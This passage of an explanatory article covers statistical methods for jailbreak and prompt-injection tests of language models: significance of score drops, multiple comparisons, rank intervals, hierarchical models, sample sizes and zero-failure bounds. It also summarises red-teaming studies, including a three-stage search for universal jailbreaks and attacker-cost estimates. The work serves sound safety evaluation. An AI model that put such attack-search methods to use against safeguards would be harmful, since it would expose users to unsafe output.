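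Vanhove (2014), in *Assessing differences of significance*, describes the usual layout for this mistake, in which two groups each have a control and an experimental condition, but the effect is significant in only one group. A jailbreak test of two systems has the same layout, with a baseline score and an attack score for each system. The mistake is especially easy to make when one system is tested on fewer prompts, because the same drop can be significant in a larger test but not in a smaller one.

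Checking whether the two drops' intervals overlap is also unreliable, but it errs in the other direction, by missing significant differences. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, explains that if the effects are independent, the joint width of two separate intervals is usually about 40% larger than the width of the interval for the difference. In the unpaired example, the intervals for A and B would stop overlapping only if the drops were 14.4 points apart, while a direct test would find a significant difference at 10.4 points.

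### The answer depends on the scale

System B lost more percentage points than A, but A lost more in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a safe answer. A's odds fell from 19:1 to about 5.7:1, a log-odds drop of 1.21, while B's fell from 4:1 to about 1.9:1, a drop of 0.72. As with the ranking formulas discussed earlier, the two measures disagree because the baselines differ.

More data would not settle which system's drop is larger. If the same four scores came from 2,000 prompts per run instead of 200, an unpaired test would correctly show both that B's drop is significantly larger in points (p = 0.02) and that A's is significantly larger in log-odds (p = 0.0005).

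This matters because many researchers compare drops with logistic regression, which works in log-odds. For the example, the fitted equation is:

log-odds of a safe answer = 2.94 − 1.21 × attack − 1.56 × B + 0.49 × (attack × B)

"Attack" is 1 for attacked prompts and 0 for plain ones, and "B" is 1 for system B and 0 for system A. The last term is the interaction, which applies only when both are 1. Its coefficient of 0.49 is the difference between the two systems' drops in log-odds, so its p-value tests whether the attack divides both systems' odds of a safe answer by the same factor, not whether both lose the same number of points.

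If the interaction were zero, B's score would have fallen from 80% to 54%, matching A's drop in log-odds. To match A's drop in points, B's score would have fallen to 70%. B actually scored 66%, so it dropped more than A in points but less in log-odds.

A linear regression with the same terms instead tests whether the drops differ in points. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) uses one to test whether jailbreaking changes three models' answers by different amounts.

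Testers need to choose the scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their conclusion. Points suit a decision that depends on how many extra unsafe answers an attack causes. Log-odds are better for testing whether an attack has the same proportional effect on the odds, and using them keeps the statistical model from predicting scores above 100%. A tester can also fit a logistic regression, convert its predictions back into percentages and compare the drops in points. Logistic regression software reports log-odds by default, so a tester who doesn't think about the scale will usually get that result.

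If an attack success rate falls for one system and rises for another, the two changes differ on any scale that keeps the rates in order. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, sent 363 attack scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish to four models that accept images and text. With text-only prompts, the attack success rate against Pixtral Large fell from 55.4% in English to 33.3% in Spanish, while the rate against Qwen Omni rose from 30.5% to 36.4%. Different people rated the two languages, which may account for part of each change. But if one panel had simply been more lenient, both rates would have moved in the same direction.

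### Many systems and many comparisons

A test of seven systems allows 21 pairwise comparisons. If all seven were equally safe and each were tested on a separate set of prompts, at least one pair would differ significantly at the usual 5% threshold about 44% of the time. The 39 systems in the draft MLCommons benchmark form 741 pairs, and about 37 of them would differ significantly by chance if all the systems were equally safe.

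Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven open-weight models in this way. They sent each model 50 direct harmful requests and 200 prompts from four families of attack, such as role-play and encoded text. Attack success differed significantly in 14 of the 21 pairs of models. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, explaining that the study was exploratory. They used a test for independent samples, although every model received the same prompts.

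The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false positive among all the comparisons to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 21, the next with 0.05 / 20, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that comparison and all later ones as not significant. The 5% limit holds even when the comparisons are related, as they are here because each system appears in six of them.

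The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results declared significant. The tester compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with *i* × 0.05 / 21, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The limit on the false discovery rate is mathematically guaranteed for independent tests and some kinds of related ones. Pairwise comparisons don't strictly meet these conditions, but the procedure usually works well on them.

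An unpaired test on the published success rates also finds 14 significant pairs. The table shows where each procedure stops.

| Position | Pair | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | 0.0015 | 0.0038 | 0.021 |
| 10 | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | 0.024 |
| 13 | Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-14B | 0.017 | 0.0056 | 0.031 |
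| 14 | Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.033 |

Nine of the 14 differences remain significant after the Holm procedure and 13 after Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a claim that would do harm if even one comparison were wrong, such as a public statement that one company's product is less safe than another's. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for differences that someone will test again.

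These comparisons concern overall attack success, and the results for drops are quite different. Mistral-7B had by far the highest success rate, at 62%, and differed significantly from all six other models even after the Holm procedure. But its safety score was already only 54% on direct requests, and it averaged 34% over the four attack families. That 20-point drop was the smallest of the seven. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop, from 96% to 62.5%.

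The difference between those two drops is 13.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 30. Mistral-7B's drop does not differ significantly from any other model's, even without a correction, mainly because each baseline comes from only 50 direct requests. The comparison is also rough because the attack prompts may not be disguised versions of those same requests.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove errors in the judge's scoring. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 18.4% under Niloy and Rahaman's main judge, a language model, and 40.8%, the highest of the seven, under a judge based on refusal phrases. They had not yet validated either judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower harm rates than the language model had.

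### Intervals for ranks

Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know a system's rank, which is also uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to compute an interval for the rank from pairwise differences. A system's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of systems that are certifiably better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are certifiably worse.

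Applied to the nine differences that remain after the Holm procedure, this gives the following ranks, with 1 for the lowest attack success rate.

| Model | Attack success rate | Rank by score | Rank interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 5 | 2 to 6 |
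| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 7 | 7 |

Mistral-7B is the only one of the seven models whose rank is certain. Any of four models could be the most resistant, and none is certain to be in the top three.

The intervals in the table have simultaneous coverage: in at least 95% of repeated tests, all seven would contain the true ranks. With marginal coverage, each interval alone has a 95% chance of containing the true rank, so the chance that all of them do can be much lower. As *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) points out, simultaneous intervals are usually wider but stay valid if a reader selects some systems after seeing the results. Leaderboard readers often do this, for example by looking only at the top three.

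Paired tests can narrow these ranks if the models answer the same prompts. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) compares leaderboard methods, including Holm's procedure applied to paired tests and a bootstrap method called Romano–Wolf. Romano–Wolf resamples the data to estimate how large the biggest difference between any two systems, in standard errors, tends to be by chance. This accounts for how the comparisons are related, which Holm's procedure ignores. Arawjo similarly criticises Bonferroni as a poor fit for comparisons that share prompts. Bonferroni is a simpler correction that compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Arawjo's software, evalstats, widens its intervals to account for the number of comparisons, and it groups statistically tied systems into bands.

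To rank systems by their drops instead, the tester would apply the same steps to the differences in drops. The intervals would usually be wider, because each drop adds the uncertainty of a clean baseline.

### Hierarchical models

Testing every pair separately wastes information when a benchmark has many systems and attack types. If an attack type works on nine systems, it probably works to some extent on the tenth, even if the tenth has few results. A hierarchical model uses this by estimating everything together. In its simplest form for a jailbreak test:

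log-odds of a safe answer = system + attack type + (system × attack type) + prompt

The plain prompts count as one of the attack types. The third term is the interaction described earlier, with one value for each combination of system and attack type. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder to refuse than others. The tester assumes that values of the same kind come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's spread, rather than estimating each value separately.

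A hierarchical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, an effect called shrinkage or partial pooling. Suppose attack types lower a system's score by 15 points on average, and a small test of one type finds a drop of 35 points with a standard error of 8. If the true drops have a standard deviation of 6 points across types, the model weights the new result by 6² / (6² + 8²), or 0.36, and estimates the drop at 15 + 0.36 × 20 = 22 points. If the standard deviation is 12, the weight is 0.69 and the estimate is 29 points. Shrinkage helps keep the tester from overestimating a drop that was large by chance, but the estimate depends on the standard deviation across types, which may be poorly known.

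*HiBayES* is one such framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that hierarchical models give steadier estimates when groups have fewer than 20 results, handle groups of unequal size and separate the sources of variation. The framework uses Bayesian methods, so the tester also states a prior for each unknown quantity.

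Luettgau and colleagues' first example has too much data to show the benefit of the hierarchical model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The ordinary 95% intervals are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost exactly what the hierarchical model gives. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals and could mislead readers, but standard errors should be narrower, because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

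*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a newer paper also based on HiBayES, has better evidence that hierarchical models have an advantage. It compares them with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On a test in which AI models carry out tasks, when the amount of data varied, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of more reasoning changed a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

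*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, proposes similar hierarchical models and analyses 22 language models on three question sets. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, where the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The hierarchical models gave the narrowest intervals for the wider population but required more assumptions.

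The main objection to hierarchical models is that their results depend on such assumptions. Luettgau and colleagues reply that stating a prior lets others criticise it, and they recommend checking what it implies before using it. This defence is fair, but their coding and reasoning example shows why the check matters. Their prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between the two domains is below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. The actual scores were 1.8 apart in log-odds. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior, but with 20 answers per domain the model would have pulled the two scores much closer together.

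The assumed shape of the distribution can matter as much as its width. A model that uses a bell curve for the effects of attack types will shrink the estimate for one very strong attack among many weak ones, attributing part of its measured effect to luck. Safety testers particularly want to find such an attack, so the model's estimate should appear next to the raw result.

The choice of model terms is another assumption. Ford and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model of attack success with terms for the system, language, input type, attack strategy, prompt and rater. They let the effect of a strategy vary between languages but not between systems, so their model cannot show that one system is unusually weak against a strategy such as role-play. Nine people rated each answer, but the model has no term for the individual answer, so it treats those nine ratings as more independent than they are.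 This probably makes the intervals too narrow.

Adding a term for the prompt also changes what the log-odds mean. An earlier study with the same scenarios, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), estimated a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds between prompts. With that much variation, an attack that has a 20% chance of success on an average prompt has a 63% chance on a prompt one standard deviation easier to exploit and a 4% chance on a prompt one standard deviation harder. The effect of an attack on a given prompt is then about 1.5 times as large in log-odds as the effect calculated from total scores. Log-odds from a model with a prompt term are therefore not comparable with log-odds from a model without one.

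Luettgau and colleagues also claim that testers who use a hierarchical model don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because the model estimates all the quantities at once. The model does reduce false positives by shrinking extreme differences towards the average, but how well it does so depends on the prior and the assumed distribution. A tester who needs a guaranteed limit on false positives still needs a correction such as Holm's procedure, which requires only valid p-values.

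Shrinkage can also settle some results that are unclear when each test condition is analyzed alone. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which examines whether ending a test early changes its conclusions, does this by pooling results from several conditions in a hierarchical model. This is reasonable if the conditions are similar, but the verdict for an unusual condition would depend heavily on results from the others.

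### When is a difference large enough to matter?

A difference between two drops, like a single drop, can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 1.4 points, a company that cares only about differences of 2 points or more can treat the systems as equal.

An equivalence test can show that two systems' drops differ by less than the margin, which is the smallest difference that matters. A non-significant p-value cannot show this. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. The tester must reject the claim that B's drop is larger than A's by the margin or more, and also the claim that it is smaller by the margin or more. With a 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

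In the example with 200 shared prompts, the 90% interval runs from −1.3 to 9.3 points. With a margin of 10 points, the drops are equivalent. With a margin of 5, they are neither significantly different nor equivalent, so the test was too small to tell.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) uses equivalence tests to check whether three factors, including the choice of model, change the odds of a successful attack by less than a set margin. It tests two margins, a 1.5-fold and a twofold change in the odds. The effects of all three factors stayed within the twofold margin, and the paper concludes that it can rule out large effects but not necessarily smaller ones.

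A twofold change in odds can still be important. It would raise an unsafe rate from 5% to 9.5%, or from 50% to 67%. The same margin in odds therefore allows an increase of 4.5 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second, so the tester has to choose the scale as well as the margin.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest concluding, without setting a margin, that two systems perform equally well if one's interval lies wholly inside the other's. Using fewer prompts makes this rule easier to satisfy, because it widens the interval. Suppose one system scores 60% on 1,200 prompts, with an interval of 57% to 63%, and another scores 50% on 20 prompts, with an interval of 30% to 70%. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second system could easily be 20 points worse. In an equivalence test with a margin, using fewer prompts makes equivalence harder to show.

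Often it only matters whether one system's drop is larger than the other's. For example, a company that wants to replace system A with a cheaper system B only needs to know that B isn't much worse. A non-inferiority test checks this using only the upper end of the interval for B's extra drop. At the 5% threshold, the upper end is 9.3 points, so B passes if the allowed margin is 10 points. Medical regulators usually require a stricter threshold of 2.5%, which raises the upper end to 10.3 points, so B would fail.

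A much less safe system could pass this test, just as it could pass a release rule based only on the drop. B passes at the 5% threshold although its attacked score was 19 points below A's. The company therefore also needs a margin for the attacked score, which B would clearly fail to meet.

### Who sets the margin?

The margin expresses how much extra harm someone is willing to accept, so statistics cannot determine it. A company can start from the number of attacks it expects. If a product receives 10,000 disguised hazardous requests a month, each extra percentage point in the rate of unsafe answers means 100 more unsafe answers a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on the hazard. A margin of 5 points might be tolerable for defamation but far too wide for help with biological weapons.

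Whoever sets the margin can decide the result, as the example with margins of 5 and 10 points showed. A developer testing its own product benefits from a wide margin when it wants to show that a new version is no worse, while a competitor or a seller of security tools may prefer a narrow one. Goel and colleagues let the organisation that releases the product set the acceptable drop. That organisation knows its users, but it doesn't bear all the harm that an unsafe answer causes.

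In medicine, researchers state and justify the margin in the trial plan, and regulators can challenge it before the trial begins. Testers of AI systems could similarly publish the margin, the scale and the list of comparisons before the first run. For severe hazards, there is a good case for letting a regulator or an independent body set the margin, because the people at risk are often not the developer's customers. For milder hazards, buyers can choose their own margins, provided the tester publishes the interval for the difference as well as a pass or fail result.

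The margin also needs to be measured from the same reference system for every version. If a developer instead compares each new version with the one before and allows the attacked score to fall by up to 3 points each time, five releases could lower the score by 15 points without failing a test.

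## How many prompts are needed, and what do zero failures show?

Once testers choose the smallest drop that matters, they can calculate how many prompts they need to detect it. The number depends on the test's power, which is the probability of a significant result when the true drop is that size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, so they expect to miss one in five drops of that size.

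If the clean and attacked runs use different prompts, the number of prompts for each run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the true clean baseline and p₂ the true attacked score. An observed drop is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Sampling error can make the observed drop smaller than the true one, so the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher for the observed drop to pass that line 80% of the time.

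Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 prompts per run (7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01). Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800, because halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

In a paired test, the bracketed part of the formula becomes the share of prompts that flip minus the square of the drop. The reduction in prompts needed depends on how many flip in each direction.

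| Fall in score | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Prompts, paired | Prompts per run, unpaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% to 70% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 110 | 290 |
| 80% to 70% | 20% | 10% | 230 | 290 |
| 90% to 88% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 580 | 3,840 |
| 90% to 88% | 9% | 7% | 3,130 | 3,840 |

Pairing helps little in the last row because random flips in both directions make a two-point drop hard to detect. Collecting several answers per prompt would reduce these flips.

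Clustering, by contrast, raises the number of prompts needed. The tester multiplies the number required without clustering by the design effect, so if the prompts come in families of ten with a within-family correlation of 0.1, 290 prompts become about 550. In a paired test, the correlation to use is the one between changes in verdict for prompts in the same family.

Comparing two systems' drops takes far more prompts than measuring one system's drop. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, system B's score fell 4 points more than system A's. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 1,000 prompts if both systems answered the same ones, or about 2,700 per run if each run used a separate set.

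Public benchmarks are often too small to compare systems that rarely fail. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur calculates the power of eight test sets to distinguish an unsafe rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power, and the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, has 59.3%. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts per system in a two-sided test.

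Low power also distorts significant results. With 520 prompts per system, Kaur's one-sided test reaches significance only if one system gives at least three more unsafe answers than the other, a gap of at least 0.58 points. The true gap is 0.5 points, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it.

### The rule of three

Some systems give no unsafe answers at all in a test. If the true unsafe rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the probability of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

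(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. With no failures in 300 prompts, the upper limit is about 1%, and with no failures in 520, it is about 0.6%. This limit is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed this rule of three in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when reports of keyhole surgery included claims of zero deaths or even zero complications. They recommend the formula for more than 30 patients.

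The rule assumes the test would have detected any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. In a jailbreak test, detection depends on the judge. If the judge misses a quarter of unsafe answers, the upper limit after 520 prompts without a recorded failure rises from 0.57% to 0.77%.

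Related prompts also raise the upper limit on the unsafe rate. Suppose the 520 prompts form families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. Dividing 520 by the design effect of 1.9 and applying the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1%, but Kaur considers this only a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the unsafe rate vary between families, gives about 0.8%.

Bayesian upper limits also depend on the choice of prior, even among priors meant to assume very little. After 520 safe answers, a uniform prior gives an upper 95% limit of about 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives about 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for using whatever real information is available instead, and warns that cautious upper limits can have the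 opposite of their intended effect in later calculations.

For example, suppose a system gives no unsafe answers to 100 prompts in each of twelve hazards. The upper limit is about 3% for each hazard, so the average of the twelve limits is also about 3%. But the overall result is zero failures in 1,200 prompts, which has an upper limit of 0.25%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of the rule, that combining limits compounds their pessimism. Comparing limits is also misleading, because a system with no failures in 300 prompts has ten times the upper limit of one with none in 3,000 only because it was tested on fewer prompts.

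### Ratios with a baseline near zero

The ratio of unsafe rates is undefined for a system with no unsafe answers to the plain prompts. The usual confidence interval for the ratio can't be computed either, because its standard error includes 1 divided by the number of unsafe answers in each run. The bootstrap doesn't help, since resampling a run with no unsafe answers always produces another run with none.

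*Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* (Möller and Ahrenfeldt, 2021) compares several ways to estimate relative risk when a group has no events. One example has no events in one group of 100 and ten in another group of 100. If these were unsafe answers to plain prompts and to attacks, the 95% limits would imply that unsafe answers became at least 1.3 times as common by one method and at least 3.2 times by another, though some of the methods substitute the odds ratio for relative risk. With 20 prompts in each group and two unsafe answers, both under attack, the 95% intervals from most methods also included a decrease in unsafe answers.

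Such intervals are still worth reporting. Möller and Ahrenfeldt point out that a fall from 10% to 0% is stronger evidence of an effect than a fall from 10% to 1%, so it makes no sense to discard the first result because a formula fails. But the absolute drop of ten percentage points avoids the problem, and *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists reporting only the absolute difference as one of the current recommendations.

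### How much evidence is a clean result?

An upper limit gives the rates that a clean result leaves open, but a regulator may instead want to know how far the result should change their mind. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. In the main examples, one hypothesis is that the system has an elevated unsafe rate and the other is that its rate is half as high. For *n* independent prompts without a failure, the ratio is

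[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing no failures at the elevated rate divided by the probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without a failure give a ratio of about 0.1. A regulator who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the odds at about ten to one in favour of the lower rate.

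If the two failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 prompts with no failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.77. The same regulator's probability for the higher rate would fall only from 50% to 44%, because a result with no failures was likely at either rate.

| Update towards the lower rate | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twofold | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
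| Tenfold | 458 prompts | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold | 915 prompts | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How large an update a regulator needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds are even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold update. A benchmark of ordinary size can provide that for failures that occur once in 100 requests, but not for those that occur once in 10,000.

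These numbers depend heavily on the choice of hypotheses. A tenfold update in favour of an acceptable rate of 0.5% against a rate of 1% takes 458 prompts. It takes about 255 if the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and about 2,280 if it is 0.9%. A tenfold update also does not show that the system is safe, since a rate of 0.5% would still mean 50 unsafe answers in 10,000 hazardous requests.

Kaur also argues that when failures are common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. If the higher of the two rates being compared is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits. However, both results then favour the lower rate. A rate of 1% predicts about five failures, so seeing only one favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. With 520 prompts, the higher rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to favour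 it and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

### Attacks that break every system

The same calculation applies to attacks that adapt to the system. The two unsafe rates become the probabilities that the attack succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptably safe one. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against the first and 10% against the second, one failed attempt has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, the ratio is 1, and neither a success nor a failure helps the tester determine which kind of system they have.

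A system may be safe even if an attack succeeds against it 90% of the time, because the judge may count harmless nonsense as a success, or the attack may need access that no real user has. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a test is informative. The tester also needs to know how often the attack succeeds against acceptably safe systems, and Kaur accepts that this is hard to estimate. The tester can measure the success rate against unsafe systems by running the attack on a system known to have the dangerous behaviour.

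All of Kaur's sample sizes assume approximately independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. To run a second, the tester must start again with a different operator or random seed. Related prompts also weaken the evidence from a fixed benchmark. If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a beta-binomial model raises the number needed from 458 to about 655. If all ten prompts in a family always got the same verdict, the tester would need 4,580.

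The independence assumption matters even more to the paper's claim that some failures are too rare for any feasible benchmark to rule out. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, Kaur puts the boundary for a twofold update at about one failure in 70,000 requests. That budget is an assumption and would grow if answers became cheaper. An attack that searches for weaknesses might also find rare failures in far fewer trials than random prompts would, which Kaur acknowledges would move the boundary. The argument is convincing for fixed lists of prompts but leaves open how much a skilled search could establish.

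### Near-zero rates in a system card

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's abilities and test results, reports prompt injection tests in several settings. It gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows results with extended reasoning turned on. The card's prompt injection tables give no intervals, so the Wilson intervals are calculated from the published counts.

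| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | 95% interval for scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Browser, with safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 | 0% to 2.9% |
| Browser, without safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 4.8% to 14.6% |
| Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1.3% to 31.5% |
| Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 20.1% to 48.0% |

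The last two rows have almost the same share of successful attempts but very different patterns. In the graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. Treating the attempts as independent would give an interval of 0.3% to 0.9% for the success rate, but that interval doesn't measure how many other scenarios would have a similar weakness. With only 14 scenarios, the share of scenarios with such a weakness could be close to a third.

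The Decoder reported the browser result with safeguards under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with success in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, given ten attempts each. The zero also reflects the safeguards more than the model, because attacks on Claude Mythos 5 also succeeded in no scenarios with safeguards but in 71 of the 129 without them. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in one scenario with safeguards, which is no evidence that it is worse than Opus 5.

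In the card, Anthropic sometimes acknowledges chance variation. When the share of successful attempts in the graphical interface rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with safeguards on, Anthropic attributed the rise to one extra success and called the difference indistinguishable from noise. It is less careful with ratios. In a separate test of 28 scenarios, it describes GPT-5.6 Sol as ten times as likely to be successfully attacked as Opus 5, based on the rates of 20.0% and 2.0% given earlier. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed at 20% but the true rate for Opus 5 were 1% or 4%, the ratio would be 20 or 5, respectively.

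Finding zero successful attacks in one setting may not mean there would be zero in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, although attacks on the same model through a graphical interface often succeeded. Its 2026 article on the Opus 4.8 card adds that other developers' cards did not separate their results by setting.

Older documents often gave too little information to calculate a confidence interval. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result reported with both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. That result, from Anthropic's Claude 2 card, was harmful answers on four of 328 prompts, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers collected five answers per prompt, and the card did not state how many of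 the 1,640 answers were harmful, so a reader cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

### Attacker cost as a measure

An alternative is to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, do this for FAR.AI's tests of random and expert-guided attacks, described earlier. They look for universal jailbreaks in three stages:

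1. They try every attack on eight requests in each of five risk domains, such as cyberattacks, and keep it for the domains where it succeeds on at least four.
2. They test the remaining combinations of attack, model and domain on 24 new requests and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. They run the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain and count an attack as universal if it succeeds on at least 75%.

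The simplest cost measure divides total spending on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It comes to $58 for Grok 4.5, with 63 jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18. Wilson intervals that account for uncertainty in the counts alone are about $46 to $74 for Grok and $180 to $440 for Gemini.

A second measure models an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak:

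cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × adjustment for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests and fully tests only the attacks that succeed on at least four. The full test uses 103 requests, the number needed to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with 80% power in a one-sided test. Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for an attacker who skips the eight-request screen.

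| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spending per jailbreak found, all domains | $58 | $278 |
| One jailbreak for cyberattacks, with screening | $206 | $581 |
| One jailbreak for cyberattacks, without screening | $954 | $6,200 |

Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to set a lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold. The $14,200 bound is 245 times the $58 for Grok, but only 15 times the $954. Both gaps could be larger, since $14,200 is a minimum.

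The $14,200 figure also looks more like a common ceiling than a separate measurement of each model. Under the published formula, the cost depends on a model's price per attempt and on the size of the screen. Yet the same bound appears for all four models wherever the attacks included no universal jailbreak, and it is nearly the same whether the screen uses one request or 30. The order of the models is better supported, because it stayed the same in every sensitivity check.

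By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks means up to 0.3% of all possible attacks of this kind could still be undiscovered universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues estimate that their building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 working attacks.

The judge's errors make this count conservative. On a sample checked by people, the judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful ones. With those error rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal. The sample contained no confirmed successes against its Claude and GPT models, so it is unknown how often the judge misses successful attacks on those models.

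The cost covers only API charges for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, not the attacker's time. Expertise matters a great deal, since 231 of the 500 expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 18 of the 1,000 random ones. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they consider especially effective against the most robust models. The $14,200 bound therefore does not cover the methods most likely to work on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
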